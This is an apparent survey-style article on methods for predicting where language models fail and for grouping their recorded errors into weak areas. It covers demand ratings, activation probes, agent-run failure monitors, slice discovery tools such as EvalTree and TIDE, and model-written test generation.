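| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

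The target falls two levels short on the second scale but has more ability than it needs on three others. The method therefore predicts failure because of the second scale. The prediction would change to success if the target's ability on that scale rose to 5 or the question's demand on it fell to 1.

This reasoning assumes that a strength on one scale can't make up for a weakness on another. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested formulas that relax this assumption. The formulas turn each difference x between ability and demand into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−x), and average the results. The four differences in the example become 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. The lowest clearly indicates failure, but the geometric mean of all four (the fourth root of their product) is 52%, which barely favors success over failure. With 18 scales, one shortfall would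 usually lower the mean even less.

Even so, the best formula of this type ranked questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.76 across the targets, but its predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average. Comparing abilities with demands seems better for ranking questions and suggesting why a question is hard than for giving an exact chance of success.

The *Nature* version replaces the four-scale example with one using a real model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, demands only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model gets 90.5% of the set right. On OlymMATH Hard, where the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, it gets 13.3%.

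The model also gets 59.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. A developer who mistook GPQA for a reasoning test might conclude that the model reasons badly, when a lack of knowledge is a more likely cause of the score. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of explanation causal, although the two benchmarks differ in more than one demand.

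### Predicting success from the ratings

The main assessor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Its inputs are the 18 demand ratings and unguessability. Each tree divides the questions by rules such as "is the demand for logic above 3?" and records how often the target succeeded in each resulting group. The forest averages the trees' estimates. Each target has its own forest, trained on that model's right and wrong answers, so the forest reflects the model's abilities without using the ability levels.

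Zhou and colleagues compared the forest with two assessors that work from the question's text. One is a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters that they trained further for this purpose. The other averages the embeddings of all the words in a question and feeds the result to another random forest. A word's embedding is a list of numbers that represents the word based on which words tend to appear near it.

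They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks withheld from training, and on whole benchmarks withheld from training. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the 15 targets with more weight on the more accurate ones. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the actual success rate.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks: AUROC | Calibration error | Withheld tasks: AUROC | Calibration error | Withheld benchmarks: AUROC | Calibration error |
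|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 1.1 | 0.810 | 2.2 | 0.747 | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.840 | 4.3 | 0.788 | 7.5 | 0.692 | 12.1 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 3.2 | 0.740 | 4.7 | 0.480 | 11.4 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings and the fine-tuned LLaMA rank questions equally well, but the ratings are better calibrated. Once GPT-4o has produced the ratings, training and testing the forest takes about four seconds per target on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for LLaMA. The ratings also work better on unfamiliar material. On withheld benchmarks, the word embeddings rank questions slightly worse than chance.

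An AUROC of 0.75 means that, a quarter of the time, the forest rates a random failure as more likely to succeed than a random success. Its rankings are useful for choosing which questions to test first, but they aren't accurate enough for telling a user that a particular answer will be right.

The drop on withheld benchmarks also varies a lot between target models. The forest's AUROC falls from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. The models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning lose the most, and these are closest to the models people use now.

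Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. One is that 63 tasks don't cover enough combinations of demands. The chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench has combinations that are rare elsewhere, so a forest that hasn't seen them has to extrapolate. The researchers hypothesize that broader training data would restore performance to its level on familiar tasks. The other reason is a shortage of very hard questions. The best models often succeed even at level 5, so high ratings don't separate their failures from their successes. But hard questions are scarce on familiar tasks too, so this can't explain the whole drop. The forest may also have learned to recognize familiar tasks from their typical ratings, which wouldn't help with a new benchmark.

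Some of the forest's accuracy comes from how tests are built. Using only atypicality, volume and unguessability, it still had an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks, 0.70 on withheld tasks and 0.64 on withheld benchmarks. These measures reflect features such as the number of answer options, which matters little for most requests to a chatbot. But removing all three and keeping the other 16 ratings lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02 in each test, so the forest can predict success nearly as well from the abilities and knowledge that a question requires.

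GPT-4o was the easiest target for all three assessors to predict on familiar tasks. This may be partly because the researchers removed questions when the judges disagreed about GPT-4o's answers, which probably left it with cleaner results than the other targets. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings, but that can't be the main reason, because two of the assessors don't use them. The predictions were similar when another model, DeepSeek-V3, did the rating.

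The preprint and the *Nature* version report the same average AUROCs and calibration errors, and the same numbers of models, tasks and questions, but they describe some results differently. On withheld tasks, the two rival assessors score 0.79 and 0.74 in both versions, but the preprint says their performance "slightly decreases", while the *Nature* version says it "considerably decreases". The preprint also calls the 0.86 agreement between GPT-4o and the human raters a correlation in one place. The *Nature* version makes clear that it is an index of how close the ratings are.

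### Looking inside the target before it answers

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) recorded activations after a model had read a question but before it began to answer, and used them to train a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of success.

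To get training labels, the researchers had each model answer the same maths and coding questions several times. They collected 50 answers per question from the smaller models and 5 from GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model with low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons. They trained some probes to predict whether a single answer would be right, and others to predict whether the most common of five answers would be. For each probe, they also chose which layer of the model and which position in the text to use.

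The table compares the probes' AUROC on maths with that of two simple predictors. One uses the words in the question, with more weight on rare ones, and the other uses only the question's length.

| Target and method | Questions right | Linear probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, single answer | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, single answer | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
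| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning, best of five by vote | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning, best of five by vote | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning, best of five by vote | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probes usually beat the simple predictors. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, question length worked better. On coding problems, the words alone predicted the success of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B slightly better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.81.

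The probes get worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer, although the model gets more questions right. This may be because the outcome depends increasingly on what happens during the reasoning, while the probes use activations from before the reasoning starts. The activations may also still contain the signal in a form that a linear probe can't use. At the high setting, a small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.76. But the same kind of network did worse than the linear probe at predicting how often the model would succeed, as opposed to whether it would.

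The size of the decline is uncertain because the maths figures are averages over three test sets, one of which, the 2025 AIME contest, has only 30 questions. If a model gets most of those right, there are very few wrong answers to rank.

A model's activations also reflect how hard people find a problem, and more clearly than how hard the model will find it. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this on school maths contest problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. The probes' estimates of student difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true scores, while their estimates of the model's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64 with the true rate. Student difficulty was still a worse guide to GPT-OSS-20B's failures than the probe was, so knowing how hard people find a problem isn't a good substitute for testing the model.

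A signal that works in one subject may be weak in another. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Cencerrado and others, who looked for a single direction in the activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. That direction predicted success well on factual questions but reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K. Training or running a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which people don't have if they use the model only through a company's website or API.

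### Predicting a judge's grade

A model can also try to predict its own result. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, with 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters, to predict before answering how a judge model would grade their response. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, compared all the models' responses to a question, along with any reference answer, and graded each response "great", "ok" or "bad". The questions came from five datasets covering medicine, factual trivia, competition maths, scientific coding and university-level exams.

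The smaller models typically did no better than guessing when they saw only the question, and some did worse. The models with reasoning training were often better, but accuracy varied widely between datasets.

The researchers then gave each model a "report card" with the grade it had received most often on each dataset. This especially helped smaller models and those without reasoning training. Training small models on past grades also helped, without a report card. Ashley and colleagues report that accuracy improved on average by up to 55% with report cards and 52% with training.

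The scientific coding dataset was an exception where neither approach helped reliably. The researchers suspect that the judge wasn't good enough to grade the code, in which case the models were trying to predict partly arbitrary grades. Even where predictions do improve, a model may have learned which answers the judge grades highly, and those aren't always correct.

The report cards may also have helped by showing the model which kinds of task are hard for it, because they summarize results on the same five datasets that supplied the test questions. Suppose a model gets "bad" on 27 of 30 competition maths problems, and its report card lists "bad" for competition maths. If it recognizes this kind of problem and repeats that grade every time, it will be right 90% of the time. But its predictions would not distinguish the three problems it can solve from the other 27, so its AUROC on the 30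 problems would be 0.5.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

The same confusion affects predictions about agents, which can run for hours and use a lot of computing power before anyone knows whether they will succeed. Developers want a monitor that detects a failing run early enough to stop it. Published monitors often have a reported AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue that monitors may get these scores mostly by identifying which tasks are hard.

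Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each. It succeeds in eight attempts at task A and two at task B. A predictor that ignores what happens during the runs gives every attempt at A an 80% chance of success and every attempt at B a 20% chance. There are ten successes and ten failures in total, so there are 100 ways to pair a success with a failure:

| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Result |
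|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 64 | Correct order |
| A | A | 16 | Tie |
| B | B | 16 | Tie |
| B | A | 4 | Wrong order |

A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC, which covers all the runs together, is (64 + 16)/100, or 0.80. If the comparison includes only attempts at the same task, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The predictor looks good overall but can't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

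Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues express the relationship as

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. In the example, w is 0.32. It shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. With 250 tasks like A and 250 like B, w is about 0.0013. A monitor that could perfectly order the attempts within each task, with everything else unchanged, would raise the pooled AUROC from 0.8000 to only 0.8006. The most useful ability for a monitor would hardly affect its score.

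The researchers found the same pattern in records of real agents. In every collection of runs they examined this way, more than 99.9% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models. One collection has 80,036 runs by three Llama models on software problems. A predictor that knew only how often each model had failed at each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, and exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that used the run itself did much worse overall and only slightly better within tasks:

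| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Failure rate for that model and task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictions improve as a run goes on, but only 44% of the runs lasted 20 turns. A monitor that waits 20 turns misses many failures and saves less by stopping the rest. In a second collection, with 67,074 runs by a single model, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.5 even after 20 turns. Monitors from other research groups and probes of the agents' activations also predicted poorly early in a run.

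### When the difference matters

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the prediction is for. Someone deciding whether to stop a run has already chosen the task. In the example, a rule that stops any run with less than a 50% chance of success would stop all ten attempts at task B, including the two that would have worked, and let both failed attempts at task A continue. The rule amounts to never attempting task B, which someone could decide without a monitor.

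Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs to estimate how accurate a monitor must be for early stopping to help. With a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early led to more solved tasks only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

A developer looking for weak areas, by contrast, needs to compare tasks. If the agent fails eight times out of ten at task B, the task deserves attention, and it doesn't much matter which two attempts succeeded. A high pooled AUROC can therefore be useful to the developer, even if it comes mostly from comparisons between tasks.

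But the predictor has to work on tasks the agent hasn't tried. The one that scored 0.945 was given the agent's failure rates, so it couldn't be used to find new failures. When the researchers predicted failure from the text of a software problem and the name of its code repository, the pooled AUROC was only about 0.60 in the first collection and 0.62 in the second. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a higher score from Ge and others, who reached 0.84 on unseen problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, without using the runs.

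When the data include several agents, a predictor can also improve its score by recognizing the weaker ones, which doesn't help identify the kinds of tasks where any one model is weak. This effect was small in a collection with 17 models, where the model's name alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.83 for the task's subject and the benchmark designers' difficulty label together.

The same caution applies to assessors for single questions. In the ADeLe battery, GPT-4o answers 98.9% of the questions in a date arithmetic benchmark correctly but only 27.2% of those in ChemLLMBench. On a test with 1,000 questions from each, an assessor that based its predictions only on which benchmark a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.88. It would identify chemistry as a weak area for GPT-4o, but it could not predict which chemistry questions GPT-4o gets wrong. To see whether an assessor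 can find a weak area within a task, researchers need to measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones across different questions in that task.

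## Grouping recorded errors into weak areas

Once a model has taken a test, its errors are known and don't have to be predicted, but a developer with a thousand wrong answers still has to work out what those answers have in common. Several methods automate this by finding groups of questions that the target model often gets wrong and describing each group in words.

Researchers first studied this problem, called *slice discovery*, in image classifiers and other deep learning models. A slice is a set of similar inputs on which a model does badly, such as photographs taken at night. *The Spotlight* (2021) found slices without using information about demographics, topics or genres. *Domino* (2022) used embeddings that cover both images and text, so it could describe a slice of images in words.

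### Using labels that already exist

Many tests label their questions by topic or skill. A researcher can run the target model on every question, group the answers by label, calculate each group's coverage and error ratio, and flag the groups above a cutoff. The label then serves as the failure description.

Stringham and colleagues used this method to check whether weak areas exist. If a model's errors were spread thinly over hundreds of topics, a short list of warnings would not help users much. The researchers analysed answers to MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled with 49 curriculum standards, and to parts of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They flagged any label with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three.

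| Target model | Questions | Labels flagged | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MathCAMPS | 1 | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MathCAMPS | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU health subjects | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU maths subjects | All 5 | 100% |

So weak areas do exist, but a user who heeded the one warning about GPT-4o would still meet almost nine-tenths of its errors. In the last row, every maths subject passed the cutoff, so the labels only show that GPT-3.5-turbo was bad at this kind of maths in general. The MathCAMPS counts leave out the 0%-accuracy topic mentioned earlier, which could be the clearest weakness in the data or a sign of a faulty answer key.

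If no label passes the cutoff, the model may still have weak areas that the labels don't match.

### Clustering similar questions

When there are no suitable labels, a program can group questions by their embeddings. Each embedding is a list of numbers, like the word embeddings described earlier, but it represents a whole question. Questions with similar content tend to have similar embeddings.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in IntegrAI, a method for finding situations in which people should change how much they rely on an AI system. Each region it finds has a centre, a radius and a set of weights that determine how much each dimension of the embedding counts.

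The algorithm adjusts these numbers in small steps to maximize the region's gain, which is how much people's decisions would improve if they followed the region's advice ("use the AI" or "ignore it") instead of their usual habits. Penalties keep the region from becoming too small or too large and from mixing examples that call for opposite advice. The algorithm then looks for another region, counting only gains that earlier regions don't already provide.

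Stringham and colleagues adapted IntegrAI to look only for model failures. They started by assuming that the model does well everywhere, so that the algorithm would search for exceptions. Each region had to contain between 3% and 20% of the questions, and the model had to get at least a third of those wrong.

A language model then describes each region, starting from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside it. The program embeds the description to find two counterexamples: the outside example most similar to the description and the inside example least similar to it. The program adds these to the examples given to the language model, which writes a new description, and the process repeats.

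Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the lack of traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when the pictures contained them. The program then found a similar picture from outside the region, a city street at night with many cars. After two revisions, the description specified an uncongested highway.

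Neither IntegrAI nor Domino came close to recovering the true regions in tests on simulated AI systems and people with known strengths and weaknesses. The tests used the adjusted Rand index, on which random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. IntegrAI scored 0.17 on MMLU, compared with 0.11 for Domino, and 0.07 on everyday photographs, compared with 0.04. On road scenes, Domino did better, with 0.05 to IntegrAI's 0.02.

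Stringham and colleagues also tried *mapper graphs*, which allow clusters to overlap. The program divides the embeddings by magnitude into overlapping bands, clusters the questions within each band, and links clusters that share questions. It then merges linked clusters that contain errors, as long as this raises the product of coverage and error ratio. Finally, a language model describes the best merged clusters.

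That product favours large groups. In the worked example at the start, with 1,000 questions and 200 errors, the fraction sums would score 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, while the group of all questions would score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, even though a warning about every question is useless. Merging groups can therefore turn a specific weak area into a vague one.

### Contrasting wrong answers with right ones

A language model can also read the questions and suggest patterns. In the simplest version, which Stringham and colleagues call Direct, GPT-4o receives all the questions the target got wrong and lists what they have in common. This method can mistake a common kind of question for a difficult one. If 80% of a test consists of word problems, about 80% of the errors will probably involve word problems even if the target is no more likely to get them wrong than other questions.

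D5, from Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, reduces this risk by comparing two sets of texts. To find weaknesses, a researcher puts the questions the target got wrong in one set and those it got right in the other. The method works as follows:

1. A language model sees samples from both sets and a stated goal, such as finding what makes the target fail. It proposes descriptions that might fit the first set better. The program repeats this with different samples until it has 60 candidates.
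2. A second model checks whether each description fits each question. If "contains a negative word" fits 40% of the wrong set and 15% of the right set, its score is 25 percentage points.
3. The program discards any description whose score could easily be due to chance, using a strict cutoff (p = 0.001).

To test D5, Zhong and colleagues created 300 pairs of text collections. Each pair had a known difference and a distracting one that was irrelevant to the goal. When GPT-4 proposed descriptions of the difference and D5 checked them against the data, the top answer was correct 27% of the time. Without the check, accuracy was 8%, so GPT-4 often proposed wrong descriptions.

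Even a correct description of a weak area may not give the cause of the errors. For example, if most questions with negative words are also long, their length could be causing the errors.

### Reading weak branches off a tree

The right level of detail is hard to choose in advance. "Algebra" may be too broad for a useful warning and "quadratic equations with fractional coefficients" too narrow. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, addressed this by arranging a benchmark's questions in a tree, with broad skills near the top and specific ones further down:

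1. A language model writes a short phrase for the skill each question requires.
2. A second model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into 2 to 10 groups, using the number that separates them best. It then divides each group again in the same way, down to single questions.
4. Working upwards from the bottom, a language model summarizes the skills in each group.

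The program then looks for weak branches, starting at the top. For each branch, it tests whether the target's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user chooses. It reports a branch only if all the sub-branches with at least 20 questions are also significantly weak. If a model does badly in algebra overall but well in basic operations, the program doesn't report algebra. It checks further down and may report abstract algebra instead.

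On MATH, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those that applied trigonometry to geometric relationships. Zeng and colleagues also made synthetic test results with ten built-in weaknesses. EvalTree recovered the built-in weaknesses better than two earlier methods did for most lengths of the list of reported weaknesses.

A branch can also look weak because of a problem with the grading. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about ethical and inclusive communication. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters often preferred models that complied over models that refused.

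EvalTree groups whole questions, so it can identify the kind of question a model struggles with but not which part of the answer went wrong. *CRAFT* (2026) therefore clusters individual grading criteria, such as whether a legal answer applies the right exception to a statute. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts failures across 83 models and 35 datasets by their apparent cause, which is closer to finding failure modes than weak areas.

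### Recovering known weaknesses

Stringham and colleagues used the labels they had flagged as an answer key for testing the other methods. They hid the labels from each method, gave it the target's results, and compared the descriptions it produced with the flagged labels.

A judge model, o3-mini, rated how well each description matched a flagged label (a known weak area), from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The researchers took the best match for each flagged label and averaged these ratings to get the method's score. "Requires addition of fractions" got only a 3 for a standard on adding and subtracting fractions with different denominators, because it left out subtraction and the different denominators. The researchers considered descriptions rated 4 detailed enough to teach to users, but found that those rated 3 often left out something important.

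They also had a person rate the descriptions from the Direct method. The person's ratings differed from the judge's by 0.051 points on average. Their weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 or 0.84 depending on how heavily it penalized large differences. So the judge seems reliable for Direct, but the check didn't include descriptions from the other methods.

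| Target and questions | Known weak areas | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
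| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU maths | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct had the best or joint best score in five of the seven rows, but the worst for Claude 3 Sonnet. Giving the methods the target's written reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others, partly because the descriptions became vaguer and focused on how many steps a problem took. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, with or without the reasoning.

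The highest scores, on MMLU maths, are the least impressive because all five subjects there counted as weak areas. A method could do well by listing the topics of the wrong answers without working out which topics were harder. On MathCAMPS, where a method had to pick out a few of the 49 standards, no average score reached 4.

The scoring also favours methods that produce many descriptions, because it gives credit for the best match and doesn't penalise false warnings. The researchers also gave D5 and IntegrAI an advantage by telling them how many weak areas to find, which a developer examining a new model wouldn't know.

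### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the Claude 3 models are now old, and current models probably make few errors on school maths. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, ran a different test on five newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. With no list of known weaknesses to recover, they looked for weak groups in half of the questions from each of four benchmarks and checked whether the same groups were weak in the other half.

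Their own method, TIDE, also builds a tree. At each branch, a language model reads the questions and proposes ten ways to divide them, without seeing how the target models answered. The program then uses the models' scores to choose a division, favoring groups in which each model performs consistently and the differences between models are large.

The table shows medians over the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, calculated from the published results. TextDiff is an earlier method related to D5. The rank correlation shows whether the weakest groups in the first half were also the weakest in the second. The drop is how far the target's accuracy in the weak groups fell below its overall accuracy.

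| Method | Rank correlation | Drop on new questions | Cases with a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.54 | 2.1 points | 16 of 20 |
| EvalTree | 0.35 | 2.9 points | 18 of 20 |
| TIDE | 0.90 | 9.5 points | 20 of 20 |

EvalTree's weak groups were usually still weak, but often only slightly, so many of its warnings would be hard to justify. TIDE did much better, and an important reason seems to be that it uses the models' scores. When Chen and colleagues chose the divisions at random instead, the rank correlation stayed at 0.93 but the drop shrank from 13.6 points to 1.5. Group size may also matter, since TIDE required at least 100 questions in each group, while EvalTree by default accepts as few as five.

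TIDE's groups also transferred between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. All five models scored 1.6 to 11.7 points below their average in the groups that a tree built on the other benchmark had marked as weak.

A method can find a weak group and still describe it poorly. In *COMPREHEND*, Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had a judge model estimate how much of each EvalTree description was true of questions chosen at random from its group. On real user requests, the average estimate was 36%. The descriptions were only about six words long, and asking for longer ones added detail but made them less accurate.

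Their alternative pairs the most similar requests, writes a sentence describing only the task they share, then pairs those sentences and repeats. This raised the figure to 56%. When another model used the descriptions to predict Llama-2 7B's scores on 64 requests, the correlation with the true scores rose from 0.36 to 0.45. The correlation hardly changed for Gemma 7B.

Human help can make slices easier to recover. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tried to recover slices that people had already defined in a toxic-comment task, such as comments about a particular demographic group. Their program chose examples for an annotator to check, mainly those whose slice membership was least certain. On several slices, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the slice-membership labels.

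### Weak groups that appear by chance

Larger groups are less likely to look weak by chance than the six-answer groups in the earlier example, but it can still happen. Suppose again that a model gets 20% of questions wrong, whatever their subject. A group of 20 questions reaches an error ratio of 0.5 if at least seven answers are wrong. This happens by chance 8.7% of the time, so a search through 200 separate groups would flag about 17. With 60 questions per group, the probability falls to 1.1%, and the search would flag about two.

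The researcher can identify most of these false findings by testing each of the 17 flagged groups on 20 new questions. Only one or two should reach the cutoff again. A group where the model really fails half the time would reach it in 94% of these tests.

A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms, but it misses more real weaknesses. EvalTree tests each branch at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, and Zeng and colleagues leave it to users to account for this when they choose the accuracy threshold. In the example, a user might look for groups with accuracy significantly below 60%, although the model's average is 80%. A group of 20 would then need 13 wrong answers, which would almost never happen if the model's true accuracy on that group were 80%. But a group where the model really fails half the time would qualify only 13% of the time.

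Zhong and colleagues' system produced 3,296 descriptions of differences between text collections, and they selected 21 for people to check on data that the system hadn't used. To correct for multiple tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to set the significance cutoff so that, on average, no more than 10% of the accepted findings would be false. Thirteen of the 21 descriptions passed. Checking just those 21 cost about $1,500.

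### Weaknesses that the data can't reveal

Experiments with known labels test whether a method can recover known categories, which may be easier than discovering new ones. MathCAMPS labels describe topics that curriculum designers had already named. A model might instead fail on questions that contain irrelevant numbers, whatever their topic. Stringham and colleagues' scoring would not credit a method for discovering this weakness, because no label describes it.

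Every method is also limited to the weaknesses that appear in its data. *The Spotlight* notes that its method can reveal a systematic error but can't prove that a model has none. A weakness that affects only two questions in a benchmark will look like noise, and one that affects no questions will leave no errors to group. For example, MathCAMPS contains only math problems, so analyzing its results can't show that a model gives bad legal advice.

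## Using one model to write tests for another

Testing whether a model gives bad legal advice requires legal questions, and writing hard ones by hand is slow and can be expensive. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) put the cost at hundreds or even thousands of dollars per question for some benchmarks that need leading experts.

A fixed benchmark also gives every model the same questions. *AUTODETECT* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers build benchmarks to rank many models, not to follow up one model's mistakes. If a model gets a question about leap years wrong, the benchmark may have no other leap-year question to show whether the mistake was a fluke.

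A second language model, the *tester*, can write those extra questions. The target model answers them, a program or a judge model marks the answers, and a language model summarizes the failures. In many systems the tester also uses the results to decide what to ask next. But nobody has checked the new questions in advance, so the findings are reliable only if the answers are marked correctly.

### Two early systems

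*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces MultiMon, a system that detects errors without an answer key. MultiMon tests CLIP's text encoder, which turns captions into embeddings. Many image generators use CLIP to process a user's request, so two captions with nearly the same embedding tend to produce nearly the same picture. "A table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" should produce different pictures, so if they don't, at least one picture is wrong.

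MultiMon searches a large collection for pairs of captions that CLIP encodes as similar but a different text encoder encodes as clearly different. GPT-4 reads the 150 closest pairs and suggests general types of failure, such as ignoring negation. GPT-4 then writes new pairs of each type, and MultiMon checks whether CLIP confuses those too.

GPT-4 found 14 types of failure across two collections, and for 12 of them CLIP confused at least half of the new pairs. When GPT-4 was asked to predict CLIP's failures without seeing any pairs, it named only 2 of the 14, so it wasn't just repeating information about CLIP from its training data. The researchers also checked the output of five image generators and found errors on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of a baseline's.

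This trick is hard to use on chatbots, where two different questions can have the same right answer. AutoDetect therefore uses written reference answers, and it splits the work among three roles based on school exams. An Examiner divides a subject such as mathematics into categories and then into specific points. A Questioner writes five questions on each point, then more questions modelled on those where the target model scored worst. An Assessor reads the low-scoring answers and suggests new points for the Examiner to add. GPT-4 supplies the reference answers and scores each response out of ten, and a score of three or less counts as a failure.

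By this measure, Claude 3 Sonnet failed 31.0% of the questions on instruction following, maths and coding, and Llama 3 70B failed 21.5%. These aren't failure rates for ordinary use, because the Questioner concentrates its questions on the target's weak areas.

### Letting the tester choose the subject

AutoDetect needs a person to name the subject. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) left that to the tester as well. In their system, ACD, the tester writes *task families*, each a short program containing two related tasks, the instructions for the target, and a scoring rule. If a task has only one right answer, the rule can compare the target's answer with it. For a short story or a legal argument, the rule calls a GPT-4o judge, which returns a yes or a no.

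ACD repeats these steps thousands of times:

1. The tester reads some earlier families from an archive, which starts with trivial tasks such as repeating a greeting, and proposes a new one.
2. The target tries the draft. The tester sees the result and can revise the family up to five times, to fix mistakes or adjust the difficulty.
3. A program turns the family into an embedding and finds the five most similar families in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the new one and decides whether it is "interestingly new". If not, ACD discards it.
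4. The target makes five attempts, and has to succeed in at least 60% of them to pass.

With GPT-4o as both tester and target, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new families for $450, or about 34 cents each. The families covered 25 broad areas, including code, puzzles, poetry and contracts. About 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty check at the end. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that more remained to be found, but GPT-4o may also have applied the check too loosely.

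The choice of tester matters a lot. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new families, many on unusual combinations of subjects, such as quantum-inspired models of language. This broadened the coverage, but few users will need the additions.

Some of the failures are easy to verify. When asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't replace "dog". But with only two tasks per family, ACD can't give a useful failure rate for any one kind of task, so someone has to follow up on the failures with more questions.

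### Did people agree with the judge?

Lu and colleagues had people with experience of chatbots review the tasks from the GPT-4o run. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also decided whether each of GPT-4o's answers was correct, and the table compares their decisions with the automatic scores. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

| | Scored as correct | Scored as wrong |
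|---|---|---|
| People said correct | 72.2% | 6.4% |
| People said wrong | 17.0% | 4.5% |

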